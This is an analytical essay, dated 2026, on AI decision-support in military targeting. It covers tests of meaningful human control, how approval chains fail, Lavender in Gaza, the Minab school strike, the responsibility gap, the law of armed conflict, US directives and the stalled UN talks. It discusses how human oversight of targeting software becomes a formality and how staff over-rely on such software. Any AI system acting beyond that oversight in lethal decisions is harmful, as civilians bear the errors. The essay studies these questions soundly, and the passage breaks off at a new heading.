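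RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, which builds on the King's College London research on simulated crises, predicts that AI's most important effect on nuclear strategy will be to help people think differently about escalation, risk and bargaining. Holmes and Wheeler similarly hope that AI could help leaders understand an adversary, but the models in Payne's games sometimes badly underestimated their opponents.

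Opponents can also share warnings of attack. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprinted essay from 1960, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with a potential enemy against surprise attack. Egypt and Israel did this after their 1975 agreement on Sinai, when American civilians ran sensor stations near the main mountain passes and reported what they detected to both governments. A false alarm there was less likely to start a chain of responses because each side knew what the other had been told.

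Private forecasting software doesn't offer that reassurance, and better sensors can make an opponent more afraid. A system that finds every missile launcher can show that none is preparing to fire, but it can also supply the target list for a first strike. The opponent cannot easily tell which use the system's owner intends, and if he thinks his launchers would not survive a strike, he has more reason to fire them early.

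## Human approval and human control

Armed forces usually respond to worries about bad forecasts by promising that a person will approve any action based on them. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) quotes the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as saying that "humans will always make final decisions" on what to shoot. An army can keep that promise without giving the person who approves a strike any real chance to reject it.

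### Three tests of control

*Meaningful human control* is control by people who have the information, time and authority to change the outcome. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive ones beyond such control. But the idea also applies to a headquarters where software only makes recommendations. Suppose the colonel at the river has to approve an artillery strike on the wood where the drone filmed the trucks. She controls the strike if it passes three tests:

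- *Information.* She can see the evidence for the strike, the evidence against it and the age of each item.
- *Time.* She has long enough to examine the evidence, ask about it and get an answer.
- *Authority and means.* She may refuse without first proving the software wrong, and the guns will not fire if she does.

Passing two of the tests isn't enough. An hour spent on a misleading file may only make her more confident in it, and a complete file doesn't help her if she has ten seconds to read it.

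van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, set a stricter standard. They want people to make every moral decision, meaning every decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy, and machines to make none. A machine may carry out a moral decision that people have already made, as a torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew chose.

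Taken literally, their standard would rule out most decision-support systems, because a ranked list of options influences a commander's choice. But they also accept software that helps people make moral decisions, for example by estimating the risk to civilians, so they probably don't mean it that strictly. The three tests are easier to apply, because they allow software to influence the colonel as long as she can find out how it does so and can overrule it.

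Van Diggelen and colleagues also warn against giving people impossible tasks. If an automated car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, the driver is in charge but can do nothing useful. A headquarters that asks an officer to approve a strike seconds before the guns fire puts her in the same position.

### How a chain of approvals can fail

Suppose the trucks in the wood belong to families who have fled a nearby town. A police officer reported this at midnight, but the software set his message aside because it mentioned no weapons or military vehicles. The staff receives a target file with the drone image, the radio burst and the label "bridging trucks".

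Four people then approve the strike. The intelligence officer confirms that the image fits the label, and the artillery officer confirms that the guns can reach the wood. A lawyer checks that the file's estimate of zero civilian deaths is within the permitted limit. The colonel sees their three approvals and adds her own.

None of the four has seen the police report, so they all fail the information test. The software predicts that the trucks will leave in four minutes, which gives each person about one minute, too little to ask what the file leaves out. They also fail the authority test, because the first three may each reject only the part they check, and by the time the file reaches the colonel, the division above her has scheduled the strike and only the division can cancel it.

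More approvals would hardly help. Let *v* be the share of mistaken files in which a careful reader could see the mistake, *d* the chance that one reader catches a visible mistake, and *n* the number of readers, who check independently. The share of mistaken files that get through is

(1 − *v*) + *v*(1 − *d*)ⁿ

If *v* is 0.2 and *d* is 0.5, four readers let through 81 percent of the mistaken files and eight readers let through 80 percent. If the headquarters instead attaches the reports the software set aside, and this raises *v* to 0.6, four readers let through 44 percent.

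An essay in E-International Relations (2022) raises a further problem with *decision points*, moments when planners expect the commander to make a key choice, usually from options they have already listed. If software monitors the battle and alerts the commander when she reaches a decision point, it influences when she decides as well as what she knows. If it misses one, she may not realise that she had a choice.

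### Who should be able to stop

If only the colonel can stop a strike, everyone else's doubts have to reach her in time, but letting anyone stop it makes mistaken stops more common. If ten people each wrongly objected to 2 percent of sound strikes, independently of one another, at least one of them would object to about 18 percent of sound strikes.

The harm done by holding fire to consider an objection depends on the target. Waiting usually does little harm when the target is a building that will still be there in an hour, but a ship's crew with a missile seconds away has no time to wait. For planned strikes on fixed targets, a sensible rule would let anyone in the chain pause a strike by giving a reason. A commander could then let it go ahead, but only after someone other than the person who proposed the target had looked into the objection.

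Stopping a whole force is harder than stopping one strike. If the colonel withdraws the forecast of a northern crossing an hour after the reserve has left, the reserve needs another hour to return, and no one can recall shells that have already been fired. She can stop some units later than others, so to stop the whole force she has to act before any unit takes a step she cannot reverse.

A stop order also has to reach every unit, and enemy jamming may prevent that. The brigade could instead require fresh confirmation before each dangerous step, so a unit without a connection would hold its fire. But the enemy could then paralyse the brigade by cutting the network. A reasonable compromise would require confirmation for shelling the wood but let a disconnected unit defend itself on its own judgment.

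### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that Layton used to support his argument about attrition. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described it in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had relied heavily on its output early in the war, although a sample check had found errors in about 10 percent of cases. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

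The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently check that each target complies with international law and the military's own directives.

Both accounts include software that combines information about individuals. They disagree about whether its output served as a list of people to attack and how carefully officers checked it. Tired officers may not have followed the written rule requiring an independent check, and six anonymous officers can't show how often their colleagues broke it. Records of how long officers kept each file open and what information they looked at would be much better evidence than the rule or the testimony.

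The Israeli military said it struck 15,000 targets in Gaza in the first 35 days of the war, or about 429 a day. Approving a day's targets would take 2.4 person-hours at 20 seconds each, or 71 person-hours at ten minutes each, which would require nine officers working eight-hour shifts. These figures only illustrate the scale of the workload, because not all the targets came from Lavender. For example, another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings.

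Nine officers is a small number for an army at war, so the number of targets alone would not have forced anyone to approve a target in 20 seconds. But even ten minutes may be too short to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group. If each check took five hours, 429 targets a day would occupy about 268 officers. An army that could not spare them would have to attack fewer targets or accept weaker checks.

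More time would not have fixed the check the officer described. Confirming that a target is a man could catch cases in which the software had wrongly marked a woman, but not cases in which it had mistaken a man for a militant of the same name.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths and noted that nobody had independently confirmed them. The conflict research group Airwars later identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, all 13 or younger (Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*).

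The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. The school also had its own website, as Army Times notes, so people outside Iran could have identified the building.

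The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although an initial military review found that its forces were probably responsible. Hegseth announced a formal investigation in March. It has reportedly been almost finished for months, but the report remains secret. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing.

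The fullest account of what went wrong therefore comes from officials involved in the investigation who spoke anonymously to reporters. According to the Los Angeles Times, they described several missed chances to prevent the strike. One intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven with other potential targets. The site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

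Earlier reporting had left Maven's role unclear. Gupta cites a former senior defence official who warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven had nominated the school, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. According to the newer account, the site was in Maven before the strike, but that account does not establish whether the software's ranking or a person's choice put it on the first day's list.

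The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be right, because software can work as its maker intended while its users expect a check that it does not perform.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission wrote that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. The anonymous officials instead emphasised the building's outdated classification. Both explanations could be true,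 but catching each error would have required a different check. Confirming a commander's location takes intelligence that is hours old at most, whereas any clear photograph from the previous eight years might have exposed the mistake about the building.

If the officials' account is accurate, the approval process failed the information test most clearly. The staff who reviewed the target worked from the outdated classification, and the analyst's remarks were in another system. Time was also short. Political leaders wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets took hours in past conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

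According to a War on the Rocks article on AI in targeting, 1,000 strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision. But that is the average interval between strikes, and staffs can review many targets at once and prepare them in advance. Ten teams working in parallel would have more than 14 minutes for each target. At Minab, the military had years to correct one database entry, so the shortage of time on the eve of the war explains only part of the failure.

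The authority test is harder to judge from outside. Lawyers and commanders have traditionally reviewed targets and could presumably have rejected this one. But Hegseth had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the site, partly because planners had decided not to involve them. The officials could not say whether a review would have exposed the mistake, but it would have made it somebody's job to ask who used the building.

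### What witnesses told Congress

In September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US Congress, held a hearing on military AI. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." According to Army Times, she doubted that one person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said AI had cut the time some decisions took in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

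The commission opened with a case from Kirkuk, Iraq. In 2004 an American squad leader, Nick Ellison, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. This shows what a person on the spot can notice, but it is only one case, and other soldiers have misread faces with fatal results. An officer approving a strike from a distant headquarters usually can't see the target's face, so the file she reviews has to include any information that might change her decision.

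Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate focused too much on how autonomous a system is. He wanted policymakers to ask how a system fails in a particular environment and whether investigators can reconstruct its recommendations afterwards. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties state whether AI played a part. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether strikes involving AI kill civilians more or less often than other strikes.

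Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, cautioned against blaming AI for every problem. Commanders decide how much harm to civilians they will accept, and software works within the limit they set. He also told the commission that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery, the kind of check nobody completed at Minab.

Suppose a headquarters has 1,000 buildings on its target list and ten have changed use since an analyst last looked. Checking each one by hand for ten minutes would take 167 hours. Software that compares old and new images might flag nine of the ten, along with 50 buildings that have not changed. A person could check those 59 in about ten hours and find the nine that have changed. The danger is that everyone then treats the other 941 as safe to attack, including the one the software missed.

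### Where the saved time goes

The strongest argument for AI in this work is that it gives people more time to think. Suppose a team has 40 person-hours a day to handle 20 targets, or two hours for each. Preparing each file takes an hour and a half, which leaves half an hour to check the target. If software cuts preparation to six minutes, the team can spend nearly two hours checking each target, almost four times as long as before.

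But a commander may use the same software to demand more targets. If the team has to handle 200 a day, preparation takes 20 hours and leaves six minutes to check each one, far less than before the software arrived. The software therefore leaves more time for judgment only if someone limits the number of targets. The Air Force trials that Henley describes do not show what commanders would do, because they scored the plans and not how people used the time saved.

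Human judgment is most valuable for questions that no target database can answer. The War on the Rocks article separates the lawyer's question of whether a strike is legal from the policy adviser's question of whether it is wise. In its hypothetical example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is also secretly discussing a ceasefire. He is about to move, and killing him would almost certainly end the talks. Software could remind a general of the talks if somebody had entered that information, but she would still have to decide whether they matter more than killing him.

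### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Van Diggelen and colleagues describe *team design patterns*, reusable ways to divide work between people and machines. They illustrate several with a surveillance drone that photographs an area from low altitude. If civilians appear, flying low invades their privacy, but flying higher makes the search less thorough.

In one arrangement, the drone flies itself while a person watches its images. When civilians appear, the person takes over and chooses the altitude, weighing the needs of the search against the civilians' privacy. The person can base this decision on current information, but must be alert and know the situation well enough to take over.

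In another pattern, the person decides before take-off that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule. This gives the person time to think but doesn't help with surprises. A third pattern adds a final human decision to the advance rule, so someone can still respond to the latest information. The machine can also detect a moral question and alert a person. This saves human attention, but nobody is alerted if the machine fails to detect civilians.

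In the river example, the colonel could use the third pattern by forbidding strikes on woods near a refugee route and reviewing any strike elsewhere. The police report would then matter both when she drew the forbidden area and when she reviewed the file. The pattern would fail if the software set the report aside both times.

To explore how such teams might work, the researchers had eight soldiers carry out a virtual-reality search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. The soldiers walked on a treadmill through a simulated town after an explosion. Several thought meaningful human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robots' actions, because that would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing.

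The researchers had not yet chosen particular patterns for the teams, so the trial cannot show which pattern works best. Eight people's impressions are also weak evidence about control, since someone can feel in control while approving mistakes. But the result suggests that asking for approval at every step could be a problem, because soldiers who find it burdensome may start to approve without looking.

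### Limits agreed in advance

Some armed forces already let machines act alone within narrow limits. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of Goalkeeper, a naval gun that has an automatic mode for firing at incoming missiles without a person's approval. Crews use this mode only against fast missiles in open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. The crew still decides when to use force, but does so earlier, when it checks that these conditions hold and turns the mode on.

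Such limits give people time to think, but the information behind them gets older between the decision and the event. The limits are most useful when their conditions are easy to check. "Only in open water" is easier to check than "only against military buildings", because the database may be wrong about which buildings are military.

A limit can also cover the age of the evidence. A headquarters could refuse to strike any building unless a person had examined an image of it from the past 90 days. If the accounts of Minab are right, that rule might well have saved the school, since the walls and the football pitch had been visible for years. The rule would be easy to apply to fixed targets but impossible to apply to a rocket launcher that appears for ten minutes.

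The War on the Rocks article recommends that, before allied governments fully integrate AI into targeting, they agree which judgments must stay with humans. A staff officer could then cite the agreement when a commander asks for speed. An agreement that people must make "important" decisions would be too vague to help her much. It would have to specify, for example, that a named officer must decide whether to accept the expected civilian deaths and must see the evidence behind that estimate.

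### Checks at machine speed

Advance limits cannot cover everything, so the article also proposes a second AI system to challenge the first one's recommendations. It would act as a red team, testing each target against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the first system worked. It might look for a recent photograph, a nearby hospital or a coalition partner who would object. People would then see the objections beside the recommendation.

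The article acknowledges that software may determine which options a commander sees, which it calls a "triage trap", and that examining the machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. It reasonably treats these as problems that a good design must solve. But an AI red team has the weaknesses of any dissenting program built on a similar model, and an outdated database would mislead both the red team and the system it checks.

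Palantir has added a limited version of such a check to Maven since the Minab strike. It reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. An unnamed person told the Los Angeles Times that it had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but a useful test would also measure how many mistakes the check missed and how many of its warnings were false.

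GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* summarises a January 2026 study by NATO's Science and Technology Organization. The study presents a wider range of 17 possible approaches, including technical design, measures of situational awareness and training. The researchers concluded that control depends on people and organisations as well as software, and needs attention throughout a system's life. Minab illustrates the role of organisations, because the staff who used to review risks to civilians had gone, and a better screen would not have brought them back.

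### Required pauses

A designer can also force people to slow down. Gupta suggests adding "friction" so that users do not rely on automation inappropriately. In a headquarters, the approval button might stay locked until the officer had opened the newest image and written one reason the target could be wrong. This would be a form of cognitive forcing. The meal-planning experiment is only weak evidence of how it would affect officers in a war.

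A pause that only adds time is much weaker. If the file contains no evidence against the strike, an officer who has to wait ten minutes will probably spend them reading the same file again. Pauses also become less effective with repetition. An officer who has to write a reason for each of 429 targets a day may soon paste in the same sentence each time.

An army could test all these designs in one exercise. The organisers would put 20 schools and clinics among 1,000 simulated targets and include evidence of their real use in the data. They would randomly assign staffs to use ordinary approval, an age limit on images, an AI red team or a required pause, then count how many protected sites each staff approved, how many valid targets it rejected and how long it took. Half the staffs should work under a deadline short enough to make a commander want to skip the checks.

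## Responsibility, law and the soldier who disagrees

Even a headquarters that uses all these checks will sometimes kill the wrong people. Suppose the strike on the wood goes ahead and the shells kill 11 people from the families who had fled there. The software set aside the police report, four officers each approved their part of the file, and a gun crew fired at a map reference. When the relatives ask who is to blame, everyone involved can truthfully name someone else.

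### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call this problem the *responsibility gap*. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn from experience, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Adapted to a forecast and a staff, the argument runs:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and prevented it.
2. The engineers could not foresee that their software would discard this report on this night.
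3. Each officer controlled only part of the decision and had good reason to rely on the others and on the software.
4. Software cannot take the blame, because punishing it would mean nothing.
5. Therefore nobody is to blame, although people died who should not have.

Sparrow thought a war could be just only if somebody could answer for the deaths in it, and he concluded that an army should not use weapons that leave nobody answerable.

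The second premise proves less than it seems to, because the engineers could foresee errors of this kind, though not this particular one. If tests show that the software discards one important report in 50, whoever puts it into service knows that some will go missing and can be responsible for accepting that risk. The responsibility gap is therefore narrow for software with a measured error rate and wider for forecasts that nobody has been able to test, though an officer may be at fault for relying on such a forecast at all.

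The problem in the third premise predates computers, and armies deal with it through *command responsibility*. In military life, a commander answers for whatever her unit does. Criminal law is narrower and holds her liable for crimes by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although his lawyers argued that he had lost contact with many of them.

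Command responsibility is a good reply to the claim that nobody has to answer for a collective act. A colonel who orders a strike must account for it, however many people and programs contributed. The reply is weaker for criminal guilt, because the legal rule requires a crime by subordinates, and an honest mistake usually isn't one.

Under international law, states are responsible for what their armed forces do, and a state can owe compensation for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. A drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows the difference. American analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours and concluded that its driver was preparing a bombing. The driver was an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and poor communication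 but no violation of the law. The Pentagon punished nobody, but it admitted the mistake and offered the family payments.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an attack changes after a commander approves it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, so it hunts for them one by one. If the resulting attack is unlawful, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible.

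When one brigade uses another's forecast, responsibility is similarly hard to assign, because the colonel using it never commanded the staff who produced it. The commander over both brigades could name an officer in advance to accept the forecast's known error rate for particular uses. She might accept it for moving reserves but not for shelling woods. She would be responsible for that decision even if nobody could have caught an error in the forecast at the time.

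### The moral crumple zone

When responsibility is unclear, blame often falls on the person nearest the accident. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of automation, calls this person's position the *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, quotes a definition in which the human in an automated system "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions". Unlike the responsibility gap, where there is nobody to blame, the moral crumple zone leaves one person with blame that belongs to several.

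In 2018 an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software did not recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The backup driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, which was a serious mistake. But Uber's decisions had also contributed to the death, and no one else faced a criminal penalty.

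If a military promises that a human always makes the final decision, its headquarters has an obvious person to blame when a strike goes wrong. To judge whether that officer deserves the blame, investigators could give the same file and deadline to 20 similar officers without telling them what happened. If 17 approve the strike, punishing the officer on duty will do little to prevent the next mistake, and the investigators should look at the file, the software and the deadline. If only two approve it, the officer on duty was probably careless.

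### What the law requires before an attack

The law of armed conflict places duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack. The fullest statement of these duties is in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as binding customary law.

The rule of *distinction* allows soldiers to attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, the protocol requires attackers to treat them as one, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual has contained a similar presumption since 2023. *Proportionality* forbids attacking even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Attackers must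 also take *feasible precautions*, which means doing everything practicable to verify the target, choosing methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

Expected harm and anticipated advantage are both predictions, so the law cannot forbid all action based on forecasts. Courts also judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his retreating army, but they did not. An American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him on this one because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

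A wrong forecast is not a crime in itself, but a commander who never asked how often the forecasts were wrong, or who ignored a quick way to check one, may have failed to take feasible precautions.

A forecast of how regular enemy forces will behave hardly affects distinction. If the trucks in the wood are bridging trucks, the colonel may attack them whether or not the enemy means to cross that night. The 60 percent forecast does affect proportionality, because destroying the trucks brings less military advantage if the enemy may not use them.

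### A car that moves like earlier attackers

The law is harder to apply when the forecast concerns people in civilian clothes. Suppose men in ordinary cars have been firing mortars at the brigade's fuel depot. Software compares the route of each car on the nearby roads with those of earlier attackers, who tended to drive slowly past the depot, stop behind a wall and turn off before the checkpoint. In a month it tracks 10,000 cars, of which ten carry attackers. It flags nine of those ten and 1 percent of the cars without attackers, or about 100.

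Only about one flagged car in 12 carries attackers. The others may carry people such as a taxi driver looking for an address or a father who avoids the checkpoint because soldiers frighten his children. With so much doubt, the brigade has to treat the people in a flagged car as civilians and may not attack it. The brigade may instead send a drone to follow the car or a patrol to stop it at a safe distance.

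Suppose the drone films two men loading a long, covered object, and this happens with 80 percent of the flagged attackers and 2 percent of the other flagged cars. About seven attackers' cars and two innocent ones would then show both signs, so the chance of an attack would be 78 percent. The object could still be harmless, such as a rolled-up carpet. No treaty sets a probability at which doubt ends, and what is reasonable depends partly on the alternatives. If a patrol can safely stop the car, firing a missile is very hard to justify. If the men get out and set up a mortar, they are taking part in the fighting, and the colonel no longer needs the forecast.

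Even a 99 percent forecast that the driver will attack may not make him a lawful target yet. A civilian who will fire a mortar on Thursday is not taking a direct part in the fighting while he shops on Tuesday. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts the journey to an attack as part of the attack, but does not count a general intention to fight. It also accepts that members of an armed group whose continuing job is to fight can be targets at any time. For that rule to apply to the driver, the software would need evidence that he belongs to such a group, and his route past a depot is poor evidence.

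Combatants wear uniforms partly so that others can recognise them, but many civilians have reasons to drive past a depot. The fact that soldiers have always identified enemies by resemblance is therefore a weaker argument for the software than the possibility that it makes fewer mistakes than a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint. An army could measure whether it does.

As with the patrol that went out because of an alarm, people watching the drone video may see what they expect to see. In Kabul, the analysts had hours of video but mistook containers of water for explosives.

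### What US rules cover

Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. Its 2012 version introduced the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The latest published version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely operated armed platforms. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets "that have been selected by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023).

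A guided missile fired at the wood would fit the second definition because the colonel selected the target. The directive's rules on testing and human judgment would apply to the missile, but may not apply to the software that put the wood at the top of her list, since it only gives advice. Just Security considers it unclear how the directive treats systems that propose courses of action, and recommends that the Pentagon clarify this. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive also doesn't bind the CIA.

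The directive may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update it. A week after the memorandum, the Arizona senator Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgment. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, and Army Times still treated the 2023 directive as current when it reported on the September hearing in Congress.

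The memorandum makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but only for the obligations in the same passage, which concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. A separate passage requires AI systems to comply with the law. Neither passage specifies who is responsible if a mistaken forecast leads to civilian deaths abroad.

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its procedures around current AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the department decided to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The department then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A supplier that cannot limit how an army uses its model can argue more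 strongly that it is not responsible for that use. The policy therefore shifts responsibility towards the government and makes gaps in the law matter more.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In a new chapter, the drafters envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". They acknowledge "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but they don't supply those guidelines. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

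Congress has not filled the gap. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). But Democrats blocked the Senate's version of the bill in July to protest against the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. The Senate had not taken it up again when Congress adjourned for the midterm elections.

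An essay published on The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the different standards that allies use. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "clear human responsibility". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, jointly supported "meaningful human control". Officers in a coalition could therefore act on the same forecast under different rules. None of these phrases specifies how long an officer must have to examine a target or what evidence she must see.

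### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Before the convention's review conference on 16–20 November 2026, campaigners asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. An expert group had already set out "elements for an instrument" that could serve as a starting point, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

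The conference ended without such a mandate. The parties agreed to keep working on a possible instrument until 2028, but did not commit to making it binding, as the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026) reports. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules. According to the Greek site InfoCom (2026), the opponents included Russia, the United States and Israel. All 128 parties have to agree, so a few can block a decision. Some observers now think states should prepare to negotiate elsewhere, as governments did in the 1990s to ban anti-personnel landmines.

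Even the treaty the campaigners wanted might not affect the colonel. Human Rights Watch describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input, and her approval is human input. A December 2024 UN General Assembly resolution addressed military AI more broadly, but it asked governments for their views and did not bind them.

### Finding out what happened

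Nobody can assign blame fairly without a good investigation. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for reducing civilian harm, which included a centre for analysis and training that federal law requires the Pentagon to operate. In May 2026 its inspector general reported serious problems with how the Pentagon was carrying out the plan. According to Army Times, the programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, funding for its civilian-harm data platform had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting.

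The loss of the data platform is particularly damaging for judging forecasts, because an inquiry can explain a single strike but can't show how often the software is wrong. That requires records of many strikes. If 2 percent of strikes hit the wrong target, investigators who examined 20 randomly chosen strikes would have a one-in-three chance of finding any mistakes. They would need to examine about 150 for a 95 percent chance. At the September hearing, Feldstein asked to what extent, if at all, the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes.

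Investigators may also be unable to recreate a forecast. Chapa told the same hearing that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs from statistical AI. The headquarters would therefore have to save each forecast, the version of the model, the reports it set aside and what each unit saw. Timestamps would also have to be consistent across the force. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the neighbouring brigade raised its estimate before the reserve moved or in response to the move.

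### Refusing an order

Soldiers have to obey lawful orders, including foolish ones. They must refuse a *manifestly unlawful* order, meaning one that would be obviously illegal to any ordinary person, and they cannot use obedience as a defence if they carry it out.

The best-known description of such an order comes from the Israeli judge Benjamin Halevy, who wrote that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it like a "black flag". He convicted a Border Police battalion commander and some of his men over killings on 29 October 1956. The commander had told his officers that day to shoot anyone who broke a new curfew, including villagers still on their way home who had not heard about it. One platoon obeyed at Kafr Qasim and killed nearly 50 people. Several officers in neighbouring villages had the same order but let people go home, and more villagers would have died if their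 platoons had acted as one with the platoon at Kafr Qasim.

An order based on a forecast rarely has such an obvious warning. The gun crew at the river receives a map reference and the label "bridging trucks", and neither looks illegal. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, so a soldier who refuses takes the risk of being wrong. A gunner with a vague doubt will probably fire. To act on her doubt, she needs to know the reason for the order and have time to question it and someone to tell.

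A unified force could give a soldier more of the reasons for an order. If a gun crew can watch the drone footage, a gunner from the nearby town may recognise her neighbours' trucks, which she could not do from a map reference alone. But if the force shares the AI's forecast without the evidence, she sees only a conclusion that everyone around her has also received, and her doubt may look like ignorance.

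A soldier who disagrees will probably have less time to object, because tight coupling removes the delay in which she could have asked a question. Objecting may also achieve less. If her crew refuses, software can give the mission to another battery almost immediately, and the families die anyway. A rule that lets anyone pause a planned strike would therefore have to apply to every battery at once. Even then, it would do nothing about armed drones that fly without a crew, since nobody is on board to refuse.

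The battalion commander who merely thinks the crossing will come in the south has no right to refuse to march north. He can state his objection, obey, and use the freedom that mission command gives him if boats appear elsewhere. His headquarters should record the objection. If he was right, the record will help investigators and protect him from blame for a forecast he disputed.

### Consent to sharing brain signals

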